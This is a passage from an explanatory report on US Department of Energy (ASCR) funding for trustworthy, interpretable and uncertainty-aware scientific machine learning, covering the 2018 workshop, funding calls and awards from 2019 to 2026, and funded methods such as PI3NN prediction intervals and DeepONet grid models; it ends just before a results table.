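# US Department of Energy funding for trustworthy, interpretable and uncertainty-aware scientific AI

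## What ASCR is and what it means by trustworthy scientific AI

The Office of Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) is the US Department of Energy programme that funds applied mathematics, computer science and supercomputers. It is part of the department's Office of Science, which also has programmes for particular sciences such as fusion energy and high energy physics. Since 2019 ASCR has issued funding calls (public invitations to propose research) for machine learning that scientists can rely on. The calls cover error estimates, stability, explanations that a specialist can check, and data and models that other researchers can find and reuse.

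ASCR spends most of its money on computing and network facilities. Congress gave it $1,116 million for fiscal year 2026, with $784 million for facilities and $333 million for research, according to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The facilities include Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, the country's first two exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Applied mathematics, where the agenda for reliable machine learning began, gets $75 million of the research money. This funding covers uncertainty quantification (UQ), the mathematical methods for stating how far a prediction may be off, and why, among other topics.

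ASCR is no longer the department's only office for AI. In late 2025 the department created an Office of AI and Quantum, which is separate from the Office of Science, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The new office oversees the supercomputing partnerships of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up science with AI, launched in November 2025. The office relies on ASCR's computers for this work.

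### Why a mathematics office took up machine learning

The department's laboratories have long used computers to solve the equations of physics where experiments are slow, expensive or impossible. The University of Colorado's *DOE Scientific Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, a summary of ASCR's 2023 call, lists the main sources of error in these simulations: inputs that nobody knows precisely, approximations in the numerical algorithms, and physics that modellers leave out or simplify because the full version would take too long to compute.

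Mathematicians answered with error bounds, proofs of stability and systematic comparison with known solutions and experiments. ASCR funded this kind of work well before it funded machine learning. It ran a programme called Uncertainty Quantification for Complex Systems from 2010 to 2013, and another on uncertainty in extreme-scale science from 2013 to 2016. The Department of Energy's *Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Enabling Extreme-Scale Science* lists Steven Lee as the contact for the second programme. Five years later he was ASCR's applied mathematics lead for the workshop that set its machine learning agenda.

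*Basic Research Needs Workshop for Scientific Machine Learning* (Baker, Lee and colleagues, 2019) makes the case for extending this work to machine learning. It contrasts scientific problems with the field's famous successes, such as face recognition, where developers know the right answers and mistakes are usually obvious. In materials discovery or particle physics, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so nobody can simply count the errors. Scientists have to ask instead how much data a method needs, whether slightly different data would change the result, and whether anyone has tested the assumptions. Decades of theory help with those questions for simulations based on differential equations. For machine learning, Baker and colleagues write, they are "at best poorly understood and at worst not even being asked".

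Their cautionary example is the Sleipner offshore oil platform. Engineers trusted a sophisticated simulation too much, and the platform was lost in 1991 at an estimated cost of $180 million.

This argument came from applied mathematicians, who concluded that the field needed more applied mathematics. The organising committee came from national laboratories and universities, the institutions that would receive the research money. Still, the central point doesn't depend on who made it. A good test score on past data is weaker evidence than it looks when there are no known correct answers to check a model against.

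### The 2018 workshop and its six directions

The workshop ran from 30 January to 1 February 2018 and drew more than 120 people from laboratories, universities, industry and federal agencies. Nathan Baker of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory chaired it. It covered scientific machine learning (SciML), which is machine learning built for scientific data and simulation, often combined with known physical laws. The report followed in February 2019 and recommended six priority research directions. Three are foundations that any SciML method needs, and three are uses. The Department of Energy's *Scientific Machine Learning & Artificial Intelligence*, a short brochure on the report, lists a key question for each direction, paraphrased here.

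| Direction | Type | Key question |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-aware | Foundation | How can a model make use of what scientists already know? |
| Interpretable | Foundation | How should researchers balance a model's complexity against users' need to understand it? |
| Robust | Foundation | How can results avoid undue dependence on the choice of training data and model? |
| Data-intensive | Use | How can researchers reliably find structure in noisy, high-dimensional data? |
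| Machine learning-enhanced modelling and simulation | Use | What can learning add to predictive simulation, and what stands in the way? |
| Intelligent automation and decision support | Use | What makes it hard to manage complex systems, such as power grids, with learned models? |

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) does not have its own row in the table. Baker and colleagues discuss it mainly under the data-intensive direction, though it also comes up in most of the others. ASCR nevertheless issued a separate funding call for it within months of the report.

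ASCR's web page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still lists the six directions, along with the funding calls from 2019 to 2024. Several of those calls take their titles almost directly from the three uses. None of the calls has "interpretable" or "robust" in its title, so researchers with those aims have mostly had to pursue them under other headings.

### Accurate, robust, interpretable

The foundational terms are easy to confuse, so a hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose engineers need the peak temperature of a steel part inside a reactor under thousands of possible operating conditions. One full simulation of the heat flow takes a day, so they run a few hundred and train a neural network to predict the peak temperature directly from the inputs (heating rate, coolant flow, coolant temperature and steel conductivity). The network is a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation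 of a slow simulation. On runs that the engineers held back from training, its predictions are off by two degrees on average.

Domain awareness means building existing knowledge of the subject into such a model. The engineers know that the heat entering the part must equal the heat leaving it plus the heat it stores. They can impose that balance as a hard constraint, which no prediction may violate, or as a soft constraint, which penalizes violations during training. They can also choose a model whose structure guarantees the balance. Baker and colleagues expect domain awareness to reduce the data a model needs and make its results easier to defend.

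Now suppose the engineers drop twenty runs at random and train the network again. The average error hardly moves, but the prediction for one condition, high heating with low coolant flow, jumps by forty degrees. The surrogate is accurate but not robust. Baker and colleagues call a result robust if it stays much the same when the training data or the modelling choices change a little, or when small errors occur in the computation. The definition covers only changes that do not reflect the system itself, so a prediction should still change when the coolant slows down.

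This draws on an older idea from the theory of differential equations, where a problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data produce only small changes in the solution. Baker and colleagues want an equivalent for learning algorithms but acknowledge that they don't have one, and they list the question of when a SciML algorithm is well-posed among their open research questions. They also place reproducibility under robustness, and cite a machine learning group that spent nearly two months failing to reproduce another group's results.

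Even if the engineers fix the instability, so that retraining moves no prediction by more than a degree, the model may still be bad. Suppose the inputs included the mesh size (the fineness of the grid on which the simulation solves its equations), and whoever ran the low-flow cases happened to use a finer mesh. The network's predictions could then depend heavily on mesh size, which has no bearing on how hot a real part gets. Tests on held-back runs would not reveal this, because those runs share the same pattern, and neither would retraining. An engineer who could see what the predictions depended on would reject the model at once.

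Interpretability would let the engineer see it. Baker and colleagues ask whether people can explain the relationship between a model's input, its operation and its output. They link a user's confidence to the belief that the model accounts for the right variables, parameters and physical laws. They think science has an advantage here over explainable AI in general, because people can check an explanation against established theory.

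An algorithm may predict better after combining temperature, pressure and flow into new variables, but physical laws are hard to recognise when expressed in those variables. The report treats this as a trade-off for research to manage and does not say how much accuracy a scientist should give up for an interpretable model.

### Knowing the size of the error

Suppose, finally, that the engineers replace the network with a short formula. It is explainable because each term has a physical meaning, and stable because retraining barely changes it. For the condition that worries them, it gives 612 °C, and the safety limit is 620 °C. But the formula doesn't show whether that prediction could be off by three degrees or thirty, which matters most here. Baker and colleagues hold that a decision-maker needs machine learning to provide both a prediction and a quantitative statement of how far to trust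 it.

UQ supplies the latter. In the report's account it takes three steps. Researchers set up the model in terms of probabilities, infer its structure and parameters from data with their uncertainty attached, and carry that uncertainty forward into the prediction. In the usual notation, with *x* for the operating condition, *y* for the temperature, *D* for the training data and *θ* for the model's parameters:

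p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Instead of picking the single best set of parameters, the engineers average over all the sets that fit the data, giving more weight to those that fit better, and get a range of temperatures rather than one number. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so it has to be approximated. Baker and colleagues note that one practical approximation can severely underestimate the uncertainty, so error bars need testing just as predictions do.

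The spread has two sources, which statisticians keep apart because the remedies differ. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself. The reactor's pumps fluctuate, so the part's temperature varies even when every setting stays the same, and further data will measure that variation better without making it smaller. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Perhaps the engineers ran only a handful of simulations at low coolant flow, or have poor measurements of how well the steel conducts heat after years of radiation. More runs or better measurements would reduce it. The variance of the prediction splits accordingly:

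Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

The outer mean and variance are taken over the parameter sets that fit the data. The first term is the noise that would remain if the engineers knew the parameters exactly, and the second is how much the mean prediction varies between parameter sets.

If the aleatory standard deviation is 4 degrees and the epistemic one is 12, the total is about 12.6, because the variances add. That is larger than the 8-degree margin below the safety limit. If extra simulations reduce the epistemic part to 3 degrees, the total falls to 5 and the margin becomes 1.6 standard deviations. If the 12 degrees had come from the pumps, extra simulations would not have reduced them, and the engineers would need steadier pumps or a lower power level.

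Whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic can depend on the question. For example, variation in thickness across a thousand parts from one factory is aleatory, but uncertainty about the thickness of one part already in the reactor is epistemic, because someone could measure it.

Neither term covers the case where the simulation is wrong about the reactor. If it omits a route for heat loss, training the surrogate on more runs will only lower its estimated uncertainty without correcting the error. ASCR addressed this problem in its 2019 call on UQ. According to the text reproduced in Harvard's *DOE Scientific Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it asked for methods that learn from discrepancies between model and reality, and for uncertainty estimates that hold when a model extrapolates beyond its data, which is much harder than estimating uncertainty for familiar cases.

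All of these definitions describe research goals, and none sets a threshold at which a model becomes trustworthy. Baker and colleagues want SciML to reach the rigour of established scientific computing, by which they mean a complete description of every step, a full list of assumptions, and verification and validation of the method. Without a threshold, it is hard to judge later whether the funding has worked.

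### How a call works

ASCR usually publishes a call as two documents. For the UQ call, the Department of Energy's *Scientific Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pairs announcement DE-FOA-0002122 with LAB 19-2122, a companion for the national laboratories. The split is mostly administrative, because universities receive grants while the department pays its laboratories through their existing operating contracts. insideHPC's *DOE Announces $20 Million in AI Research Funding* (2019) reported that companies and nonprofit organisations could also apply.

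ASCR posted the call on 16 April 2019 and closed applications on 31 May. Applicants had to send a letter of intent, a short notice of who plans to apply and with what project, by 8 May. A year later, in the Department of Energy's *FAIR Data and Models for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), ASCR gave laboratories only fifteen days to send one. Deadlines this short probably favour groups that already have a team and a rough idea for a project.

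ASCR now seems to do more screening before full proposals than it did. The 2023 call required a pre-application, and each institution could lead no more than four. The Department of Energy's *Robotics and Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a May 2026 call for laboratories, set a date for ASCR to respond to the letters, about a month before full proposals were due.

Full proposals then go through competitive peer review. AIwire (2021) describes this process for two sets of projects from 2020, one on modelling and simulation and the other on decision support. Universities led some of the projects, and national laboratories led the rest.

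Congress funds the Department of Energy year by year, so a multi-year award does not guarantee all of the money. When the department announced an AI funding call for High Energy Physics, another Office of Science programme, it said that funding after the first year was "contingent on congressional appropriations". The risk is real for mathematicians, because the department's fiscal year 2027 request would cut ASCR's applied mathematics research by 22% from the year before, to $58.8 million, while cutting ASCR as a whole by only 1%. The department attributes the reduction to merging several research efforts and moving some of the work into a department-wide AI initiative.

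## The calls, the awardees and the money, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2024, ASCR ran seven calls that put the workshop's agenda into practice. Their announced totals add up to about $126 million, more than half of it from the last call. In 2026 the department opened a much larger competition, the Genesis Mission call, which spans several of its offices and has a different standard for judging projects.

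| Year | Call | Announced total | Projects | Length | Lead institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Uncertainty quantification | $1.9 million | 3 | 2 years | Oak Ridge, Livermore, Michigan |
| 2020 | FAIR data and models | $8.5 million | – | – | – |
| 2020 | Modelling and simulation | $3 million | 5 | 2 years | Purdue, Johns Hopkins, Sandia, National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Oak Ridge |
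| 2020 | Decision support for complex systems | $13 million | 6 | 3 years | A mix of universities and national laboratories |
| 2021 | Data-intensive machine learning | $16 million | 5 | – | Drawn from eight universities and four national laboratories |
| 2023 | Machine learning for complex systems | $16 million | 4 | Up to 4 years | Pacific Northwest and Johns Hopkins, among others |
| 2024 | Advancements in AI for science | $68 million | 11 (43 awards) | Up to 3 years | Oak Ridge, among others |

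Under the FAIR principles, research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The 2024 call has more awards than projects because each institution in a team receives its own award.

### From small grants to large teams

The UQ call was the smaller part of a $13 million announcement, and its three projects received about $317,000 a year each. The other $11.1 million went to two projects on algorithms and software for particular scientific problems, according to the Department of Energy (2019).

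The 2020 modelling call funded five projects at the same scale, about $300,000 a year each. The Department of Energy's award list, *Scientific Machine Learning for Modeling and Simulation*, shows that the projects were only loosely related. Guang Lin at Purdue proposed "trustworthy" deep learning informed by physics, and his was the only project title to use that word. Reese Jones at Sandia proposed neural networks with physical invariances built in, which ASCR calls domain awareness. Guannan Zhang at Oak Ridge worked on ways to train models as black boxes. The other two projects dealt with simplified models of complicated systems and with combining simulations of different accuracy.

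ASCR put more money into decision support that year, about $720,000 a year per project. The Department of Energy (2020) compared the intended uses to self-driving cars, where a learned model makes or supports decisions in real time. Errors matter more in these uses than in most research because nobody has time to check a prediction before acting on it.

Average funding per project rose again in 2021, to $3.2 million. The Department of Energy (2021) described the projects' aim as "reliable and efficient" methods, with possible uses in forecasting power grid behaviour, predicting extreme weather and analysing data from the department's large experimental facilities. In 2023 the average was $4 million. The department's announcement named two of the four projects (Department of Energy, 2023). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Spelman College would quantify uncertainties in atmospheric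 simulations and measurements, and Johns Hopkins would study 3D-printed composites and turbulent, high-speed airflow.

The 2024 call was of another order. ASCR opened it in February with $36 million, as insideHPC's *DOE $36M Funding Opportunity* (2024) reported, and by September the total had nearly doubled. The Department of Energy (2024) put it at $68 million, or about $6.2 million per project. The subject had changed as well. NJIT's *Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Science*, a university's notice of the call, lists five topics:

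- foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks
- automated workflows and laboratories
- scientific programming and knowledge management
- federated and privacy-preserving training, in which institutions can train a shared model without pooling their data
- energy-efficient algorithms and hardware

These topics don't include uncertainty, robustness or interpretability. Ceren Susut, who heads ASCR, still said the projects would make scientific AI "both more trustworthy and more energy efficient". The department also presented the awards as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and cited work under that order on foundation models and privacy. Privacy is a reasonable part of trust, but it has little to do with whether a prediction is correct.

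Oak Ridge National Laboratory led or co-led six projects that together covered all five topics, according to the lab's *ORNL projects included in $67 million from DOE for AI in science*, which gives a total $1 million lower than the department's. One, led at Oak Ridge by Olivera Kotevska, has "trustworthy" in its title and concerns privacy-preserving training. Two others use AI to help write and tune software for supercomputers.

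Some awardees appear more than once. Zhang won a modelling award in 2020 and leads one of the 2024 Oak Ridge projects, on generative AI for predicting and controlling complex systems. Johns Hopkins led projects in 2020 and 2023. These repeat awards fit the suspicion that short deadlines favour established groups, but they could equally mean that few groups do this kind of work well.

### How much of it was for trust

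Only the 2019 call was entirely about the reliability of predictions. Its $1.9 million is 1.5% of the $126 million. The figure rises to $10.4 million, or about 8%, if one also counts the FAIR call, on the view that nobody can check a model without access to it and its data.

These percentages are minimums, because ASCR also funded projects that clearly belong to the agenda, including the Purdue and Pacific Northwest projects, under calls with broader titles. The true share can't be calculated from the public record. The department's announcements don't divide a project's budget between making a model accurate and finding out how far to trust it, and the same people often do both in the same piece of work. The record does show that ASCR never issued another machine learning call of this kind devoted to uncertainty, and that the average project grew roughly tenfold while the titles moved away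 from the subject.

The seven calls account for only part of ASCR's AI spending. ASCR's web page lists fifteen AI calls from the same years. The other eight include calls on machine learning for fusion energy, brain-inspired computing, privacy and randomised algorithms, as well as EXPRESS, a recurring call for exploratory research in extreme-scale computing.

Some of the largest sums went through other channels. In September 2024 ASCR gave $87 million to nine research portfolios led by national laboratories, more than the whole AI call of that month. The Department of Energy's *Office of Science Selections from Funding Opportunity Announcements* (2024) describes the work as a mix of applied mathematics, computer science and hardware testbeds, with a significant focus on AI. In 2025 the department announced $78.8 million for the institutes of SciDAC, a long-running programme that brings together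 computing specialists and other scientists. Its award list includes LEADS, an institute for "learning-accelerated" science with members at Brown, Ohio State, Purdue and Colorado, including Guang Lin.

UQ probably gets some of this money, as it does from ASCR's ordinary applied mathematics budget. The 1.5% measures how often ASCR made uncertainty the reason for a competition, not ASCR's overall interest in uncertainty.

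### Money that Congress had not yet provided

The headline totals also overstate what ASCR had in hand. It paid for the UQ and modelling projects in full from the budgets of 2019 and 2020. The later calls relied increasingly on money that Congress had yet to appropriate:

| Call | Total | From that year's budget | Dependent on later budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support, 2020 | $13 million | $7 million | $6 million |
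| Complex systems, 2023 | $16 million | $3.3 million | $12.7 million |
| AI for science, 2024 | $68 million | $20 million | $48 million |

These three calls left $66.7 million to later budgets, slightly more than half of the total for all seven calls. The department's announcement of the 2021 awards does not separate out money left to later budgets, so the real figure may be higher.

A second reservation is that the projects the department announced in 2023 and 2024 had only been selected for negotiation, and it kept the right to cancel any of them before paying. The totals are therefore best read as planned spending. The difference matters for a four-year project, because a mathematician who hires a doctoral student in the first year is counting on funding in the fourth.

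### The Genesis Mission call

The department announced the first large awards of the Genesis Mission in December 2025. *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) describes more than $320 million for a cloud platform for scientific data and models, a consortium to build the models, 14 projects in robotics and automation, and 37 "foundational AI" awards. The department wants the systems from the foundational AI awards to be "robust, reliable, and rigorously validated", which is close to the language of the 2018 workshop.

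The open competition, DE-FOA-0003612, followed on 17 March 2026. The Department of Energy's official listing, *The Genesis Mission*, gives a budget of $293.76 million, more than twice the total of the seven ASCR calls. Six offices issued the competition jointly. It has 21 topics: 17 national challenges, such as fusion, critical minerals and the electric grid, and four needs common to all of them. ASCR is one of many participants, but it has sole charge of two of the common topics (scientific reasoning and cybersecurity) and offered to help fund suitable projects in any of the others.

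The department gives a small Phase I team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. A larger Phase II team works for three years at three to five times the yearly effort of Phase I. The department reviews each Phase I team after six months, with extensions of up to three months, and expects to promote only a small fraction to Phase II.

That review depends on "AI advantage", which the department does not define exactly. Its examples of evidence include better predictions, faster experiments, a closer link between data and experiment, and performance that keeps improving as a team adds data or computing power. Teams may also propose their own measures.

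A group could offer well-tested error bars as its advantage, but the timetable makes this a hard choice. A team can show within six months that a surrogate runs a thousand times faster than the simulation it replaces. Showing that the surrogate's error bars hold under conditions outside the training data usually takes new simulations or experiments, and a successful result looks less impressive on a chart.

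### What the call requires on validation, uncertainty and interpretability

The language of trust runs through the call, but its force depends on the topic. These are the clearest cases in the version of March 2026:

| Topic | What the department asks for |
|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Explainable AI, with traceability, verification and validation, and human oversight |
| Materials | Interpretable models of how structural materials behave under stress |
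| Electric grid | Statistical treatment of uncertainty in planning tools, and recommendations that operators can understand and check |
| Water supply | Explainable AI for regional forecasts from seasons to years ahead |
| Scientific software | Guarantees of numerical correctness, reproducible results, records of where results came from, and UQ |
| Scientific reasoning | Models with provably better mathematical and symbolic reasoning |
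| Cybersecurity | Tools that attack scientific models to find their weaknesses, with benchmarks of any accuracy lost in fixing them |

The scientific software topic is closest to the 2018 agenda. In the call, the Department of Energy argues that commercial AI coding tools can't yet produce the verified, reproducible and uncertainty-quantified results that science needs, and it makes trustworthiness one of the topic's seven focus areas. A Phase I team must choose only one area, so a team that uses AI to speed up old simulation codes doesn't have to provide correctness guarantees.

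The grid topic is better arranged in this respect because the department also tells teams building planning tools to characterise the uncertainties in their own predictions rigorously. The topic has a separate focus area for UQ, where the department asks how AI might increase the uncertainty in grid models as well as reduce it.

In the cybersecurity topic of the 2026 call, "robust" mostly means resistant to an adversary, such as someone who slips false data into a training set to steer a model towards a wrong conclusion. At ASCR's workshop, the word referred to stable results. A model hardened against known attacks may still lack that stability and give a different answer each time its developers retrain it.

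The rules that apply to every topic include much less about validation and uncertainty. Applicants have five pages for their technical case. The department's suggested outline includes half a page for the measures to use at the six-month review, but no heading for validation or uncertainty. Reviewers weigh scientific merit first, and for basic research the questions under that heading include how well a project achieves AI advantage. For applied technology only, the department tells them to ask whether the testing and validation are rigorous and realistic. None of the review questions mentions uncertainty or interpretability.

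An experienced reviewer may well raise these matters anyway, since all applications have to show sound methods. For data sharing, by contrast, every team chosen for funding must explain how it will apply the FAIR principles to its data, software and models, whatever its topic.

### The Genesis awards

On 22 July 2026 the department announced 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

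The award list from the Department of Energy (2026) gives only titles and institutions, which are weak evidence of what a project will do. At least seven titles mention uncertainty. Jacqueline Chen at Sandia is to build a foundation model for fluid flow that includes uncertainty quantification, and Kara Lamb at Columbia is to work on "uncertainty-aware" models of clouds. At least one title, from Reza Molaei at Auburn, describes an interpretable model, which is to predict how long structures last before they fail from fatigue. At least four titles concern adversarial attacks or defences. A few other projects fit the agenda but don't use its usual terms, such as one at Johns Hopkins on verified physics code and one at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte on "composable assurance" for scientific computing.

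These projects are a small minority, even by a generous count. Many of the others will presumably estimate their errors without saying so in a title, since this is standard practice in physics. But that was also true in 2020, when one title in five included the word "trustworthy".

On 8 October the department added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six more in Phase I. The 12 Phase II projects average about $13 million each and together will receive more than ASCR announced in all seven of its calls. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier announcements had "AI", and its short project descriptions are mostly about speed and design. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin (a continually updated simulation) of its SPARC fusion device, MIT will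 speed up calculations in particle physics, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop a shared system to run particle accelerators autonomously.

The department counts 297 projects in the first year, one more than the total from its two announcements. Even if each Phase I team gets only the minimum of $500,000, the awards come to about $360 million, well above the $293.76 million in the call. The most likely explanation is that the three-year projects, like ASCR's earlier ones, depend partly on future budgets.

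### New money or moved money

Genesis could add to research on reliable AI or draw money away from it, depending on where its funds come from, and the evidence is mixed. Money for the December 2025 awards came partly from the July 2025 tax and spending law, which funded AI at the department outside its annual budget. That part of the money would not otherwise have been available to ASCR's mathematicians, who were free to compete for it.

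The department's budget request for 2027 would cut applied mathematics by roughly $16 million a year, which the department explains partly by moving work into a department-wide AI initiative. ASCR's seven calls together averaged about $21 million a year from 2019 to 2024. If Congress agrees, applied mathematics will lose about three-quarters of that amount each year, and researchers who want to replace the money through Genesis will have to make their case in terms of AI advantage.

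## How the funded methods work and how they compare with wider AI trustworthiness research

The 2019 call on UQ was ASCR's smallest, but it probably contributed to one of the simplest methods for putting error bars on a neural network's predictions. Guannan Zhang led a UQ project at Oak Ridge from September 2019 to August 2021, which fits the call's subject, length and list of laboratories. According to Oak Ridge, the project aimed to use control theory to estimate the uncertainty of very deep networks, because existing methods took too much computation. During the project, Zhang and four colleagues also wrote a workshop paper on a more modest idea, prediction intervals. *PI3NN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented a full method for computing such intervals. ASCR's applied mathematics programme and Oak Ridge's own AI initiative funded that work.

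### Three networks and two scaling factors

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Many earlier methods train the network for one chosen probability, so a user who wants 95% instead has to retrain it. Intervals from separate training runs can also cross, so that the upper bound for 95% falls below the one for 90%. PI3NN avoids both problems by first learning the shape of the uncertainty and then scaling it to match the chosen probability.

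The first network, *f*, learns to predict the outcome in the ordinary way, by minimising the squared error. The researchers then add a constant, *ν*, chosen so that half the training points lie above *f* + *ν* and half below. The second network, *u*, trains only on the upper half and learns how far above the line the points typically lie at each input. The third, *l*, does the same for the lower half. Because the two halves have separate networks, the interval can be lopsided where errors in one direction tend to be larger. The bounds are:

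U(x) = f(x) + ν + α u(x)

L(x) = f(x) + ν − β l(x)

The scaling factors *α* and *β* are the same at every input. The method chooses them so that, of *N* training points, N(1 − γ)/2 lie above the upper bound and the same number lie below the lower bound, where *γ* is the confidence level. It finds each factor with a bisection search, counting the points outside the bound and halving the range of candidate values until the count is right.

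Suppose the engineers with the reactor part now have 1,000 training runs and want a 90% interval. They need 1,000 × 0.1 / 2 = 50 runs above the upper bound and 50 below the lower bound, which leaves 900 inside. The middle line has 500 runs above it. With *α* = 1, say, 184 of them lie above the upper bound, and with *α* = 4, 9 do. The search then tests 2.5, which leaves 41 above the bound, and 1.75, which leaves 87, before settling near 2.3, which leaves 50. If the same search for the lower bound gives *β* = 2.1, then at an operating condition where the middle line is at 600 °C, *u* is 4 and *l* is 2, the interval runs from 595.8 to 609.2 °C.

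For a 99% interval, the count drops to 5 on each side. The engineers repeat the search without retraining anything, and might get *α* = 4.6 and an upper bound of 618.4 °C. Since *u* and *l* are always positive, a larger factor always moves the bounds outwards, so the intervals can't cross.

The interval contains 90% of the training runs overall, but it could still be too wide at high coolant flow and too narrow at low flow if *u* and *l* have learned the local spread badly. The proof behind the method assumes that the noise is the same at every input, although Liu and colleagues say the method works in practice without this assumption. The search also counts the same runs that trained the networks. If the networks have partly memorised those runs, the intervals will be too narrow for new ones.

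### Wider intervals on unfamiliar inputs

Nothing in ordinary training makes an interval wider where there are no data. To widen it there, Liu and colleagues train *u* and *l* once to find their average outputs, then start again with the constant term in each network's last layer set to ten times that network's average. Both networks therefore begin with very large outputs everywhere. Training pulls the outputs down where there are data, and elsewhere they tend to stay high.

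The confidence score is the average interval width on the training data divided by the interval width at the new input, capped at 1. If the reactor intervals average 13 degrees wide on the training data and the interval for an untried coolant flow is 52 degrees wide, the score is 0.25.

One of their tests used records of US domestic flights from 2008. They trained the networks to predict arrival delays at the smallest airports, then applied them to larger ones, where taxi times and distances are longer. These are the average confidence scores:

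| Airports | Device on | Device off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (as in training) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Small hubs | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Medium hubs | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Large hubs | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Four competing methods all scored the large hubs at 0.83 or higher. Similarly, in a test on an artificial function of ten variables, the score on shifted inputs was 0.28 with the device and 0.80 without it.

These tests show that the intervals widen, which is useful as a warning, but not that the wider intervals contain 90% of the outcomes. How much they widen also depends on the factor of ten, which the researchers chose rather than derived from the data.

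The evidence is better on familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues computed 95% intervals for nine standard datasets, on subjects such as house prices and the strength of concrete, and varied each method's settings. PI3NN's average coverage was 94% or 95% on every dataset, and its worst result under any setting was 87%. The worst results of three other interval methods were 39%, 50% and 59%. Those methods also came close to 95% with their best settings, so PI3NN's advantage is mostly that it needs less tuning. The researchers did not compare interval widths in this test because they considered the comparison fair only between methods with equal coverage. That is reasonable, but any method can reach high coverage with intervals too wide to be useful.

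The method's developers acknowledge three limits. Each output needs its own interval and confidence score, which makes the method hard to use on models that produce images. The method is not guaranteed to warn about unfamiliar inputs, because training may leave the network with too little flexibility far from the data. When errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common, the method may need more data than is practical to collect.

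Heavy tails matter to the department because its grid and climate work often concerns extreme events. A later ASCR project addressed part of this problem. Argonne National Laboratory's *DOE grants will help advance AI techniques to address data challenges* describes a plan by Mihai Anitescu and Rebecca Willett to estimate how often events such as cascading blackouts occur. Past cases are scarce, so the plan uses simulations, sped up by machine learning, to supply the missing data.

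### Robustness: a power grid after a fault

Guang Lin's group at Purdue, which won the 2020 award for "trustworthy" physics-informed deep learning, worked on ordinary grid faults. When a transmission line fails, operators need to know within seconds whether the voltage will recover, but a full simulation is slow. In *DeepONet-Grid-UQ*, Moya, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict the voltage after a fault from the voltage before and during it. They acknowledge an ASCR award, probably Lin's.

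The model is a DeepONet, a type of network that maps one curve to another. One part takes 200 voltage measurements from the first two seconds and produces a list of coefficients. The other takes a later time and produces a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists term by term and adding the products gives the predicted voltage at that time.

The group added error bars in two ways. The Bayesian version samples many sets of parameters that fit the data and uses the spread of their predictions. This sampling approximates the average over parameters that ASCR's workshop described. The other version takes less computation because the network outputs a standard deviation along with each prediction in a single pass. Moya and colleagues call the uncertainty aleatoric in both cases, though by the usual definition a spread between parameter sets is epistemic.

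They simulated 2,000 faults on a standard model of the New York and New England grid, kept 30% for testing, and predicted the voltage at one point on the network. Average errors were about 2%, with or without error bars. The 95% intervals contained 93.3% of the true values in the Bayesian version and 94.3% in the version that needs less computation. When the group added random noise to the test inputs, as real sensors would, coverage fell only to 92.9% and 93.3%.

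This test is narrower than ASCR's definition of robustness requires. The group did not report how much retraining the network on slightly different faults changes its predictions, and the test faults came from the same pool as the training faults. *Accelerated replica exchange stochastic gradient Langevin diffusion enhanced Bayesian DeepONet* (Lin, Moya and Zhang, 2021) comes closer because the noise is in the training data. On four differential-equation problems, its sampling method gave more accurate predictions than standard training and also provided error estimates. A shortcut reduced the method's computation by up to 25%.

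The grid study also shows that the false-alarm rate depends on how an operator uses the error bars. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the error bar touches the danger zone, the model misses no voltage violations, but the false-alarm rate is 29% to 32%. If the operator waits until the whole error bar is in the danger zone, there are no false alarms. Moya and colleagues do not report how many real violations this second rule would miss, which is the most important number for preventing a blackout.

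### Interpretability: a score that leaves out explanation

The RISE in "RISE of the Machines", one of ASCR's six decision-support projects from 2020, stands for robustness, interpretability, scalability and efficiency. Karen Willcox of the University of Texas at Austin led the project, with partners at Sandia and Emory. It aimed to build digital twins, for example of an aircraft structure or an epidemic. UT Austin's *Machines Rise To The Grand Challenges of the 21st Century* lists the planned methods, which include surrogates that adapt to new data through interpretable machine learning.

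Willcox had already worked on this in *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), which uses classification trees to decide which of several physical models best matches a damaged aircraft. The trees sort sensor readings through a series of yes-or-no questions. An engineer can read the questions and object to one of them, which makes the method interpretable in ASCR's sense.

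A later product of the agenda uses the word very differently. Morrow, van Bloemen Waanders and colleagues, in *RaISE*, a 2022 poster from Sandia, Texas and Caltech that acknowledges ASCR funding, compared eight types of surrogate on a simulation of a substance spreading through a moving fluid. They defined robustness *R* by how fast the error grows as noise increases in the training outputs, scalability *S* by how fast it grows with the number of inputs, and efficiency *E* by how fast it shrinks with more data. Interpretability was a weighted average of the three:

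I = w₁R + w₂S + w₃E

The weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the user. Someone with noisy data and a large computing budget might give robustness 0.7 and the others 0.15 each. Someone with clean data and a small budget might give efficiency 0.65, scalability 0.25 and robustness 0.1. These are five of the eight results:

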